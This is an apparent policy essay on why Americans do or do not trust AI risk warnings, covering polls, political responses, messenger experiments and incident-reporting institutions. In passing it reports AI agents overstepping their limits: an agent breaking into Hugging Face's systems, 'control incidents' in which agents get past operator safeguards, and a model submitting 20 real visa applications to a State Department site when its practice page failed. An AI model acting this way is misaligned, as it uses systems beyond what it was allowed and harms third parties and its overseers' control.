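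In *Why Trust Matters* (2005), the political scientist Marc Hetherington argued that Americans need to trust the government mainly when it asks them to make sacrifices for someone else's benefit. Distrust reduced support for programmes such as welfare and foreign aid, but had much less effect on support for Social Security, which most people expect to draw on themselves. Hetherington also thought distrust helped defeat President Bill Clinton's health reform in 1994. Many Americans had wanted reform, but the plan's opponents could portray it as a takeover by an incompetent bureaucracy.

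On this theory, support for AI rules should hold up as long as the rules seem to burden only companies. Quinnipiac's question did mention slower development as a drawback, but that is hardly a sacrifice for the many people who think AI is moving too fast. Higher taxes, a delayed medical treatment or a Chinese lead in AI would be a harder test of support. So would a real bill, with a named agency, a budget and sponsors from one party or the other. The 86% should be read as support for an idea that nobody has yet campaigned against.

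In *Why Washington Won't Work* (2015), Hetherington and Thomas Rudolph add that trust matters most when a policy goes against people's ideology. Conservatives usually object to regulation more than liberals do, so its success should depend more on their trust. With a Republican president in office, Republicans trust the government more than they did under Biden, while Democrats may want rules even from an administration they distrust. If so, distrust of government should hinder AI rules less now than it would under a Democratic president. Nobody appears to have tested this for AI, and most Republicans still doubt that the government would regulate it well.

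### What followed the break-in

The table lists the main American responses, and whether the warnings caused them.

| Response | Whom it binds | Link to the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in parts of its model development | OpenAI, until it decides otherwise | Clear: the break-in prompted it |
| Policy groups' letter to President Trump, 30 July | Nobody | Clear: the letter is about the break-in |
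| Trump's talk of further controls | Nobody | Probable: it came after the break-in and the calls for a pause |
| State legislators' appeal to AI companies, 3 September | Nobody | Clear: it cites AI agents hacking companies |
| White House accord, 29 September | Nobody legally, although six companies signed | Probable: its aims match what went wrong |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Anthropic and OpenAI, which have to answer subpoenas | Possible: it covers safety incidents and other matters |
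| Three proposals in Congress | Nobody, unless one becomes law | Possible: one would cover this kind of break-in |

OpenAI's pause, reported by Axios, is the clearest case of evidence leading to action, but it was limited. OpenAI released a much more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, within weeks of the break-in.

The policy groups had wanted regulation before July. Americans for Responsible Innovation and 14 other signatories wrote to Trump that "we could not have asked for a clearer warning shot" (ARI, 2026). They asked for an investigation with independent auditors, followed by rules on testing and transparency. They also wrote that they had expected such a moment, so the break-in strengthened their argument but did not change their minds.

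The state legislators used the same phrase, "warning shot", five weeks later. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on the companies to negotiate a joint framework, verifiable by outsiders, for pacing development. The signatories had sponsored laws in New York, Illinois and California that bind companies, but they turned to a voluntary agreement because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They said the agreement should not replace government action.

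Semafor reported that Trump raised the possibility of further controls after the break-in and the industry's calls for a pause. But his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI. Bessent's objection applies to the United States slowing down alone. It is a weaker argument against audits or incident reporting, which need not slow development much.

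The administration settled on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for all AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page document that calls for four layers of checks, including outside evaluation and supervision by an independent board committee. Trump called it "morally binding". Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

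The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls, and that by 31 January 2027 they would have minimum internal standards. They also said they would "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. However, Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for auditors by signing a contract.

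Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far. The wording of the December commitments supports this. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That nearly describes what happened to Hugging Face, so officials seem to have believed OpenAI's account, whatever they thought of its leaders' predictions.

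The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is the only federal body on the list that has compelled companies to do anything. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The inquiry uses powers the FTC already had and sets no new safety standard. Its timing fits the incidents, but it also covered privacy, and no public evidence shows that the break-in prompted it. Trump's allies have vilified Amodei, so some people will suspect that the inquiry is political.

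Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, according to the news site Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One is Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as breaking into another company's systems. The drafters may have had Hugging Face in mind when they wrote that provision. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

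### AI in the midterm elections

About five weeks before Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November, 91% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll said AI guardrails were important. But in an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults in October, 35% counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran, according to EconoTimes. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) also found that the economy, health care and Iran were voters' top priorities.

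A third of adults is a large share, but they could choose several issues. Few people named AI when pollsters limited them to one or two. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) found that 1% of voters named AI as the biggest issue facing the country and another 3% named it as the second biggest, while 46% named the cost of living as one of their two. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), which covered 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts in May, also found that 1% wanted Congress to make AI its top priority. Both surveys came before the break-in, so some voters may rank AI higher now.

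If voters believed warnings about AI risk, that didn't make AI a leading issue in the 2026 midterms. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy. That leaves about three in ten for all other issues combined. The figures are from the AP Voter Poll, which WGAU's *How America voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes as a survey of about 80,000 voters.

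*Voters prioritize costs and Iran over investigating Trump for next Congress* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about four in ten registered voters wanted new laws on AI to be a high priority for Congress, roughly half the 86% who support safety standards in principle. About eight in ten wanted lowering the cost of living to be a high priority. The group that prioritized AI laws is still sizeable, about as large as the one that wanted Congress to investigate the Trump administration.

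Congressional staff had not expected pressure from voters over AI. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that in April, only 6% of senior staffers thought AI or data centres would be among the three issues that mattered most to voters, while 93% listed inflation and the cost of living.

They may have underestimated how much people care about data centres. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% of adults opposed building an AI data centre in their community, and Gallup found in October that 30% of registered voters considered data centre construction extremely important to their vote. Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac's business school said that public acceptance of AI is tested once it "acquires a physical address". This fits Jain's argument that people act on what they can see in their own lives. But politicians who respond to this opposition will be dealing with electricity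 and land, which have little to do with agents that break into other companies' systems.

### Belief is not the main obstacle

Disbelief explains only part of the opposition to AI regulation. Some opponents dispute the evidence, and Trump has dismissed the warnings about extinction. One president's doubts can matter more than the beliefs of millions of voters. But Bessent opposes a pause because he thinks falling behind China would be worse, and someone could accept every reported incident and still agree with him. Better evidence about how a model behaved would not answer that objection, but an agreement with China that both sides could verify might.

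Disbelief among experts doesn't explain inaction well either. Semafor describes an MIT survey of 272 experts, who thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2030. The survey defined a catastrophe as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

Low salience explains more, because it lets politicians safely go against majority opinion, but it doesn't determine what they do. California and New York enacted their frontier AI laws in 2025, when few voters ranked AI as a high priority, because committed legislators pushed them through. In Washington, the same lack of attention has helped an administration that, as Axios puts it, "has largely resisted binding AI regulation".

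Distrust probably weakens support for particular proposals more than it weakens the general demand for rules. Opponents can describe a bill backed by AI companies as an attempt to shut out competitors, and a powerful new regulator as incompetent or partisan. Large parts of the public are ready to believe either charge. No poll shows how much support a specific bill would lose this way, and Congress has not yet advanced a bill far enough to find out.

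It is also early to call the response a failure. The *Exxon Valdez* spill was a far more vivid disaster than the break-in at Hugging Face, and Congress had been debating oil spills for years, but Congress still took 17 months after the spill to pass a law. At that pace, a law prompted by the break-in would pass in December 2027, when the models it was meant to govern would be several generations old.

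## Which messengers can persuade people across party lines?

A law on frontier AI would probably need votes from both parties, so it matters whether anyone can make a warning credible to supporters of each. In several experiments on health care and climate change, politicians who contradicted their own party's usual position did something similar. Their advantage was usually modest, and one researcher found that it had shrunk within weeks. Three studies of warnings about AI found that people took some of the risks more seriously afterwards, but none compared messengers.

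### Speaking against one's own side

In August 2009, Sarah Palin, a former Republican governor, claimed that President Obama's health reform would create a "death panel" of officials to decide who deserved care. The claim was false, and Obama contradicted it at public meetings that month, as anyone would have expected him to. Polls found that 30% of Americans believed it in August and 33% the following July.

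In May 2010, Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, tested whether a less expected speaker would do better, using a sample of 1,701 American adults. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read a news story containing a rumour about health care reform. Some versions added a correction from the American Medical Association and AARP, which represents older people. Others also quoted either a Republican senator, Johnny Isakson, or a Democratic congressman, Earl Blumenauer, each of whom had helped draft the provisions behind the rumour. In a later check, people judged the two quotations equally forceful, so any difference in their effects should have come from the speaker.

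Across the whole sample, the three corrections worked about equally well. The one from Isakson, a Republican, had an advantage only among the 55% of people who had passed two tests of whether they were reading carefully. In that group, 69% of those who read his correction rejected the rumour, compared with 60% for Blumenauer's, 60% for the two organisations alone and 46% for the rumour by itself. His correction was the most effective one for both Democrats and Republicans. If Democrats had just been following their own party's cues, they should have responded more to Blumenauer, a Democrat. They seem to have reasoned that a Republican had no motive to defend Obama's law against the rumour unless the rumour was false.

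However, the nine-point difference between Isakson and Blumenauer could be due to chance, and it didn't last. About a week later, 58% of Isakson's readers rejected the rumour, compared with 57% of the control group, who had read no story. Only 43% of those who had read the rumour alone rejected it, so by then Isakson's correction had done little more than undo the harm of repeating the rumour.

Blumenauer's correction may even have hurt his cause. Among careful readers, support for the health reform was 37% after his correction and 48% after Isakson's. The same could happen with AI if a Democrat convinced people that an incident was real but made them warier of a law to address it.

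Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, applied the idea to a subject on which the parties were further apart. In two online experiments, with 970 and 1,338 participants, everyone read an article in which a Republican politician disputed climate science, and most then read a correction from climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians. According to their Monkey Cage article, *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018), corrections from scientists made people moderately more likely to accept that a consensus exists. But Republicans and independents responded most to corrections from Republican politicians, especially on whether climate change is serious, where the effect was as much as 15% greater than with scientists. Democrats also agreed more after a correction from a Republican than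 after one from a Democrat.

The participants were paid volunteers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and the experiments measured their opinions right after they read the article, so the effect could have faded as Isakson's did. Other researchers have been less successful. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that both kinds of message had only limited effects on people's false beliefs about science.

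### Conservative speakers in real advertisements

In the summer of 2019, Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tested conservative messengers on climate change using online video advertisements, which people can scroll past. This is a harder test than an experiment in which participants read what the researcher gives them. The Journalist's Resource reports that the advertisements ran for a month in randomly chosen postal areas of two competitive congressional districts, one near St Louis and one near Atlanta. The speakers were a retired Air Force general, an evangelical Christian academic, a former Republican congressman and the Republican head of a think tank. The general talked about military bases threatened by rising seas.

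The researchers then surveyed 1,600 people, half of them from the target areas, where people had received about seven videos each.

| What people said | Republicans without the videos | Republicans with the videos | Democrats without the videos | Democrats with the videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | 33% | 40% | 87% | 93% |
| Humans are causing it | 19% | 29% | 76% | 85% |
| It will harm future generations | 25% | 41% | Not reported | Not reported |

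These are large effects for online advertising. But the survey included only 540 Republicans, so the smallest difference could easily be due to chance. Nobody measured how long the effects lasted or tried the videos in a heavily Republican district. The comparison group also saw no videos, so the experiment can't show whether the speakers mattered. Seven videos from a Democratic scientist might have worked as well, although the earlier experiments suggest otherwise.

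*Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) tested a larger campaign and measured what people did. In October 2021, the researchers spent almost $100,000 showing a 27-second YouTube advertisement in 1,014 randomly chosen American counties where COVID-19 vaccination was lagging. In it, Donald Trump told a Fox News interviewer that he would recommend the vaccine to "a lot of people that don't want to get it". In a survey shortly beforehand, 40% of unvaccinated Republicans had a great deal of confidence in Trump's advice about the vaccine, compared with 23% for their own doctor and 11% for the scientific community.

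The average county that received the advertisement recorded 103 more first doses than it otherwise would have, or about one for every dollar spent. If the advertisement had done nothing, chance would still have produced a gain at least that large about one time in ten. The estimated effect peaked around two weeks after the campaign, then became indistinguishable from random variation. It was also weaker and less certain when the researchers gave more weight to more populous counties.

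The advertisement seems to have worked best where Trump was popular but not overwhelmingly so. It apparently had little or no effect in counties where he had won more than about 69% of the vote. Larsen and colleagues suggest that social pressure against the vaccine was strongest in those places. That autumn, crowds of his keenest supporters booed Trump when he recommended the vaccine. As with the climate videos, the researchers did not compare the advertisement with a different one, and they acknowledge that it may have worked simply because it was well made.

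### When endorsements divide people

Experiments that compared endorsers of the vaccine had conflicting results on whether politicians help. *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (Pink and colleagues, 2021) and *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) found that Republican politicians persuaded their own side. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which reports ten experiments with 85,191 Americans in total, found that politicians often did harm.

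| Endorser | Audience | Effect on willingness to get vaccinated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | All adults, October 2020 | 9 points lower overall, but higher among strong Republicans | Baxter-King and colleagues |
| Anthony Fauci | All adults, October 2020 | 5.5 points higher, with no clear party difference | Baxter-King and colleagues |
| Joe Biden | Unvaccinated adults, spring 2021 | 10 points lower | Baxter-King and colleagues |
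| Barack Obama | Unvaccinated adults, spring 2021 | 11 points lower | Baxter-King and colleagues |
| Republican leaders | Unvaccinated Republicans | 5.7% higher than with a neutral message, 7.0% higher than with Democratic leaders | Pink and colleagues |
| Trump | 387 unvaccinated Trump voters | 85% more likely than a control group to answer yes as opposed to no | Robertson and colleagues |

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from their different audiences. Pink's and Robertson's experiments included only Republicans or Trump voters, while Trump's endorsement of a vaccine in October 2020 lost more Democrats than it gained Republicans. Trump also wasn't speaking against his own interests. He hoped for a vaccine before the election, so Democrats could see an obvious motive for his endorsement. Isakson had no such motive when he defended a Democratic law.

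Timing probably mattered too. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?* reports only mixed evidence that Trump was especially persuasive to conservatives in April 2021, although experiments in summer 2020 had found that he helped. By April, half of American adults had received a dose. The rest were harder to persuade, and months of political argument had hardened their views. Biden and Obama put off even unvaccinated Democrats that spring, which surprised Baxter-King and colleagues. One explanation they offer is that people took any endorsement as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine.

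Facts and official guidance were less divisive. Information about an expected winter surge and the protection that boosters offer raised people's willingness to get one by more than eight points, with similar increases in both parties. Telling people what the CDC recommended about masks in June 2021 raised support for that policy by six points, again in both parties. Some other information had no effect, but none of the information clearly widened the gap between the parties. These results are the best evidence against relying on a famous messenger, and they fit the earlier finding that information about a policy weakens the influence of party cues.

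An AI warning is harder to separate from its messenger than advice about COVID-19 boosters was. By 2022, Americans had long experience of COVID-19 and several sources of information about boosters. But the facts about an AI model's behaviour may come from a single company's records, and someone who doubts the company will also doubt those facts.

### Experiments with warnings about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. In the two American experiments that measured how capable people thought AI was of causing catastrophes, the headlines about threats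 to humanity raised ratings by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The result was less certain on a ten-point scale.

Critics often say that extinction warnings distract from present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this. People still rated present harms as more likely than catastrophes, whichever headlines they had read.

Longer exposure to alarming material had a clearer effect. In Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 97 Americans answered questions before and after reading excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The results on whether they thought humans could lose control of AI were inconclusive. The questions about testing changed between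 the two surveys, which could account for some of the drop in confidence. If the drop is real, an alarming story could make people less willing to believe the tests behind the next warning.

In the main part of the same study, describing AI systems in human terms, such as by saying they think or make decisions, made little immediate difference to readers' views. These results give little reason to think such language causes much of the alarm over reports of AI deception, though researchers who object to its use in those reports may still be right that it is inaccurate.

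*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports two surveys of the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the argument of his co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, raised objections. Among the 89 people who answered both the before and after surveys, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

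That jump exaggerates the change, because people chose from broad ranges and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose only from 51% to 57%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

People had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so the study is weak evidence of how a sceptical public would respond. It also had no comparison group, and the speaker helped write it. Still, it suggests that people new to the argument can change their minds in an hour, at least if they are interested enough to attend.

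None of these studies varied who gave the warning. A direct test could give everyone the same description of one incident, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but attribute it to different sources: OpenAI, an independent scientist, a Democratic senator, or a Republican senator who had championed the AI industry. The researchers would also need to ask separately whether people believed the break-in happened and whether they wanted new rules, and to question them again a month later.

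### From Steve Bannon to Prince Harry

The closest thing to such a test in public life, though it had no control group, was the statement on superintelligence that Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published it in October 2025. The statement called for a ban on AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for building such AI and scientific agreement that it was safe. The other signatories included the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

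The people on the list are harder to suspect of a shared hidden motive than the AI company employees who signed the 2026 petition. Bannon, Hinton and Prince Harry don't share an employer, a party or an obvious financial interest. Someone who suspects AI researchers of exaggerating their field's importance would find it hard to suspect Beck of that.

But Bannon's signature was much less surprising than Isakson's defense of Obama's law. Bannon had attacked technology companies for years, and in 2025 Republican voters were about as concerned about AI as Democrats. He was contradicting the White House, but not what his audience already believed. Someone who had been urging the companies to go faster would have been a surprising signatory.

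Putting political opponents on one list might also reassure each side less than the organisers hoped. In Baxter-King and colleagues' experiment, naming Trump and Fauci together removed the harm done by Trump's endorsement alone, but also lost the gain from Fauci's. Similarly, a Democrat who sees Rice's name on the list will also see Bannon's. Whether the two names offset or reinforce each other probably depends on whether people read the list as evidence of agreement or just look for the name they dislike.

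There is little sign that the statement won over conservatives. Their worry about AI ending humanity was no higher in September 2026 than in 2023, while liberals' had grown sharply. This doesn't prove that the statement failed, because without Bannon and Beck, conservatives' concern might have fallen as Trump promoted the industry. The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted superhuman AI developed only once it was proven safe, or never. It conducted the interviews before releasing the statement, so those people may have agreed already, and the poll can't measure how many the signatories persuaded.

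Some critics focused on the proposal. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argued that nobody could turn such a vague statement into workable policy. A person could believe every signatory was sincere and still agree with Ball. Supporting the statement meant supporting a ban as well as believing in a danger, and a trusted messenger may be better able to convince people of the danger than to win their support for the ban.

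### What defectors risk

Bannon and Beck hold no elected office, so they had no seat to lose. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his party's primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change. Climate probably wasn't the only reason, since he had also angered conservatives by voting for the 2008 bank bailout. But other Republicans could still take his defeat as a warning, and Benegal and Scruggs mention it as an example of the risk of speaking out. Nine years later, he was one of the speakers in Goldberg's climate videos.

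The risk of losing office makes a politician's warning more credible, but it also means that few will give one. Those who do may lose their influence within their party if its supporters decide that they have changed sides. Retired military officers have less to fear from primary voters. Larsen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a general's message in favour of masks increased conservatives' support for masks. A general might also be a good choice to warn about AI-enabled cyberattacks, though probably a better one for Republicans, who trust the military far more than Democrats do.

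Someone who breaks with their party still has to compete with everyone who says the opposite. Bolsen and Druckman, in *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change*, found that politicising the science undermined a message about the scientific consensus for nearly all partisans. In the health-care debate, Berinsky found that only 10% of 52 evening news stories about death panels from 2009 to 2012 included a correction from a Republican. Most viewers would therefore have heard the rumour many times for each time they heard a Republican like Isakson reject it. In another of Berinsky's experiments, having people recall who had repeated the rumour made them less likely to reject it.

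This is a reason to find unexpected messengers on AI early. Trump has already dismissed warnings about extinction, and each time that dismissal is repeated, it becomes harder for another Republican who gives such warnings to be heard. But the parties are still much closer on AI than on climate change, and most Republicans want AI to stay under human control. If a Republican confirmed that an AI agent had broken into a company's systems, other Republicans could still accept it without giving up a belief that marks them as Republicans.

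Small effects may also be worth less for AI than for vaccines. Larsen's campaign had to show its advertisement about 116 times for each extra vaccination, which was still good value because each vaccinated person gains some protection whatever others do. A voter who becomes worried about AI gains no protection from it unless enough other people, or the right officials, also act. Because so few people vote on the issue, a messenger who convinced a handful of undecided senators could achieve more than one who moved public opinion by several points.

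## How could a warning channel earn trust from both parties?

A warning channel consists of the people and organizations that detect a danger, check it, announce it and pass the warning on to the public. Changing who does these jobs, or how they do them, can remove particular reasons for disbelief. An independent investigator can reassure people who suspect a cover-up, and a standard published before a test can reassure people who expect someone to explain away the result. Neither does much to reassure people who take their views from politicians. The measures with the best evidence are stopping companies from choosing their own auditors and being frank about uncertainty. Hardly any of that evidence comes from AI, and few studies have measured whether a channel's design narrows a partisan gap in trust.

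### Investigators who don't write the rules

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes in the United States, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the safety rules. The board began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. Congress moved the board out of the department in 1974 because accidents can expose failings in the department's own rules and supervision, according to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

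Separating investigators from regulators and industry addresses the suspicion that they are protecting someone. In January 2024, a panel filling an unused doorway blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, found that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the plane. It blamed Boeing's inadequate training and oversight of its workers, and found that ineffective supervision by the FAA had contributed. Those findings are hard to reconcile with the belief that regulators and manufacturers protect each other.

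The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) invites companies involved in an accident to lend technical staff, who know the equipment best. The NTSB form for these participants excludes lawyers and anyone representing claimants or insurers. The board then decides on a probable cause and recommends changes. Under the federal rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, investigators do not try to determine anyone's "rights, liabilities, or blame". Congress has also barred people suing for damages from using the board's reports as evidence. The findings can still embarrass a company, but it has less to lose by cooperating than it would in court.

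The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can't order anyone to act on its findings. Of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed, it counts 82% as implemented, but that figure excludes recommendations still open. It had less success after an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, reports that the FAA had not agreed to require a warning system that could have alerted the airliner's pilot 59 seconds before the collision.

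Politicians of both parties listen to the NTSB. In April 2026, the House voted 396 to 10 for a bill addressing dozens of the board's recommendations. The board's experts had helped revise the bill after its chair called an earlier version "watered down", according to PBS's *NTSB supports revised House aviation safety bill*. The vote is a good sign that an investigator can earn trust across party lines, although neither party had a position on helicopter routes to defend.

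The president nominates the board's five members, and no more than three are supposed to come from the president's party. Firings can upset that balance. President Trump fired one member, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 without giving a reason, although the law allows removal only for cause, according to Senator Warner's office (2025). He later fired another over alleged misconduct, which the member denies (PBS's *White House says NTSB member Todd Inman fired over alleged misconduct*). The Supreme Court has let Trump dismiss members of other boards with similar legal protection (Bloomberg Government's *Fired Black Board Members Push for Constitutional Accountability*). If a president can replace the investigators at will, supporters of the other party have reason to doubt the board's next report.

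The United States tried something similar for computer security in 2022, when the Department of Homeland Security created the Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled on the NTSB. Two years later, the board reported that avoidable errors by Microsoft had let Chinese hackers read American officials' email. But the board had no power to compel evidence and was part of the department. In January 2025, the new administration dismissed its members while they were investigating another Chinese intrusion. Lawmakers from both parties have now proposed a board to review cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

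No American or European law required an independent investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, calls for such an investigation after any sufficiently serious incident or near miss, and for rules on what data developers must preserve. Investigators would depend on that data much as the NTSB depends on flight recorders. In October, three federal agencies asked developers to keep logs that nobody can alter without detection, but compliance is voluntary.

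### Reporting mistakes without punishment

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident there. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The following year, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Anyone in aviation can send a report to its Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts read the report, call the sender if they need more detail, remove anything that identifies people, and send out an alert if the hazard is urgent. They add the anonymous version to a public database. The FAA waives penalties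 for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days, it involved no crime or accident, and the person has a clean recent record.

NASA's reporting system for pilots has received more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Pilots evidently trust the system. The number of accidents it has prevented is harder to estimate, because flying became safer for many reasons at once. The reports also can't show how common a problem is, since people choose what to report.

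In aviation, people report incidents to NASA, which doesn't punish them. The same arrangement could uncover dangers in AI that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incidents, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also doesn't punish the people who would report to it. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that unless operators, regulators and investigators are separate bodies, operators tend to suppress incident reports and regulators tend to politicise them.

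NIST and two security agencies now accept voluntary reports of "control incidents", in which an AI agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and gets past its operator's safeguards. They also want reports of near misses. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, gives an example of the kind of event they want reported. Anthropic asked a model to fill out a practice version of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real State Department site and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them.

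Hoefer points out that the most useful reports are also the riskiest for a company to write, because explaining what failed and when its engineers knew helps anyone who wants to sue it. GovAI recommends testing a "safe harbour" that gives some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly, but people who already distrust AI companies could see this as special treatment. NASA publishes reports anonymously, which would work less well for AI because so few companies build frontier models that readers could often guess which one was involved. Sidhu and colleagues note that collecting reports doesn't reduce risk by itself. Someone has to analyse them and make sure that developers fix the faults.

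Employees can also report what their company wants to hide. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where people can earn money by revealing fraud against the government, and 14% in other industries. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

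California's frontier AI law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, and senators from both parties proposed a federal law in 2025. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises a version of the FRONTIER Act for creating a confidential channel that employees could use without protecting their jobs. (Its sponsor has since revised the bill.)

Protecting people who report dangers makes each accusation slightly less convincing, because the accuser risks less by making it. But it should also bring many more dangers to light. And if hundreds of engineers could safely report a danger and none does, there is more reason to believe the company's assurances.

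### Who pays the auditor and who appoints the official

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested how much this matters at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Many auditors reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was well above it.

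For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the pollution limit. The plants then polluted less, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report. The experiment made these changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

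The companies that signed the White House accord will hire their own auditors. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups asked the Senate to make audits mandatory and independent. These groups ranged from Common Cause, which is popular with liberals, to the conservative-leaning Institute for Family Studies, so the idea has some appeal across party lines. AI companies could pay into a common fund, and a separate body could assign the auditors. But few people can audit a frontier model, and many of them have worked, or hope to work, for a company that makes one.

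Government AI institutes avoid the problem of payment because taxpayers fund them. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, whose head the president can fire, so each party's trust in the center is likely to depend on who is president. The center also relies on companies' cooperation for access to their models. The new regulator proposed in Congress would be in the same department. If it approved a model that later proved dangerous, it would be in the same position as the FAA after the Boeing accident, and another body would need to investigate.

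Institutes in different countries can partly make up for this by testing together. In late 2024, the British and American institutes published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A finding that two governments share is harder to dismiss as the work of one president's appointees, especially if one government is left-wing and the other right-wing.

### Panels of experts, with and without governments

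Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess climate research. They nominate experts, and the panel's leaders choose authors from the nominees. The authors summarise thousands of studies and revise their drafts after comments from other scientists and from governments. Delegates from the 195 member governments then go through the summary for policymakers line by line until they all accept the wording. The authors can refuse changes that contradict the science.

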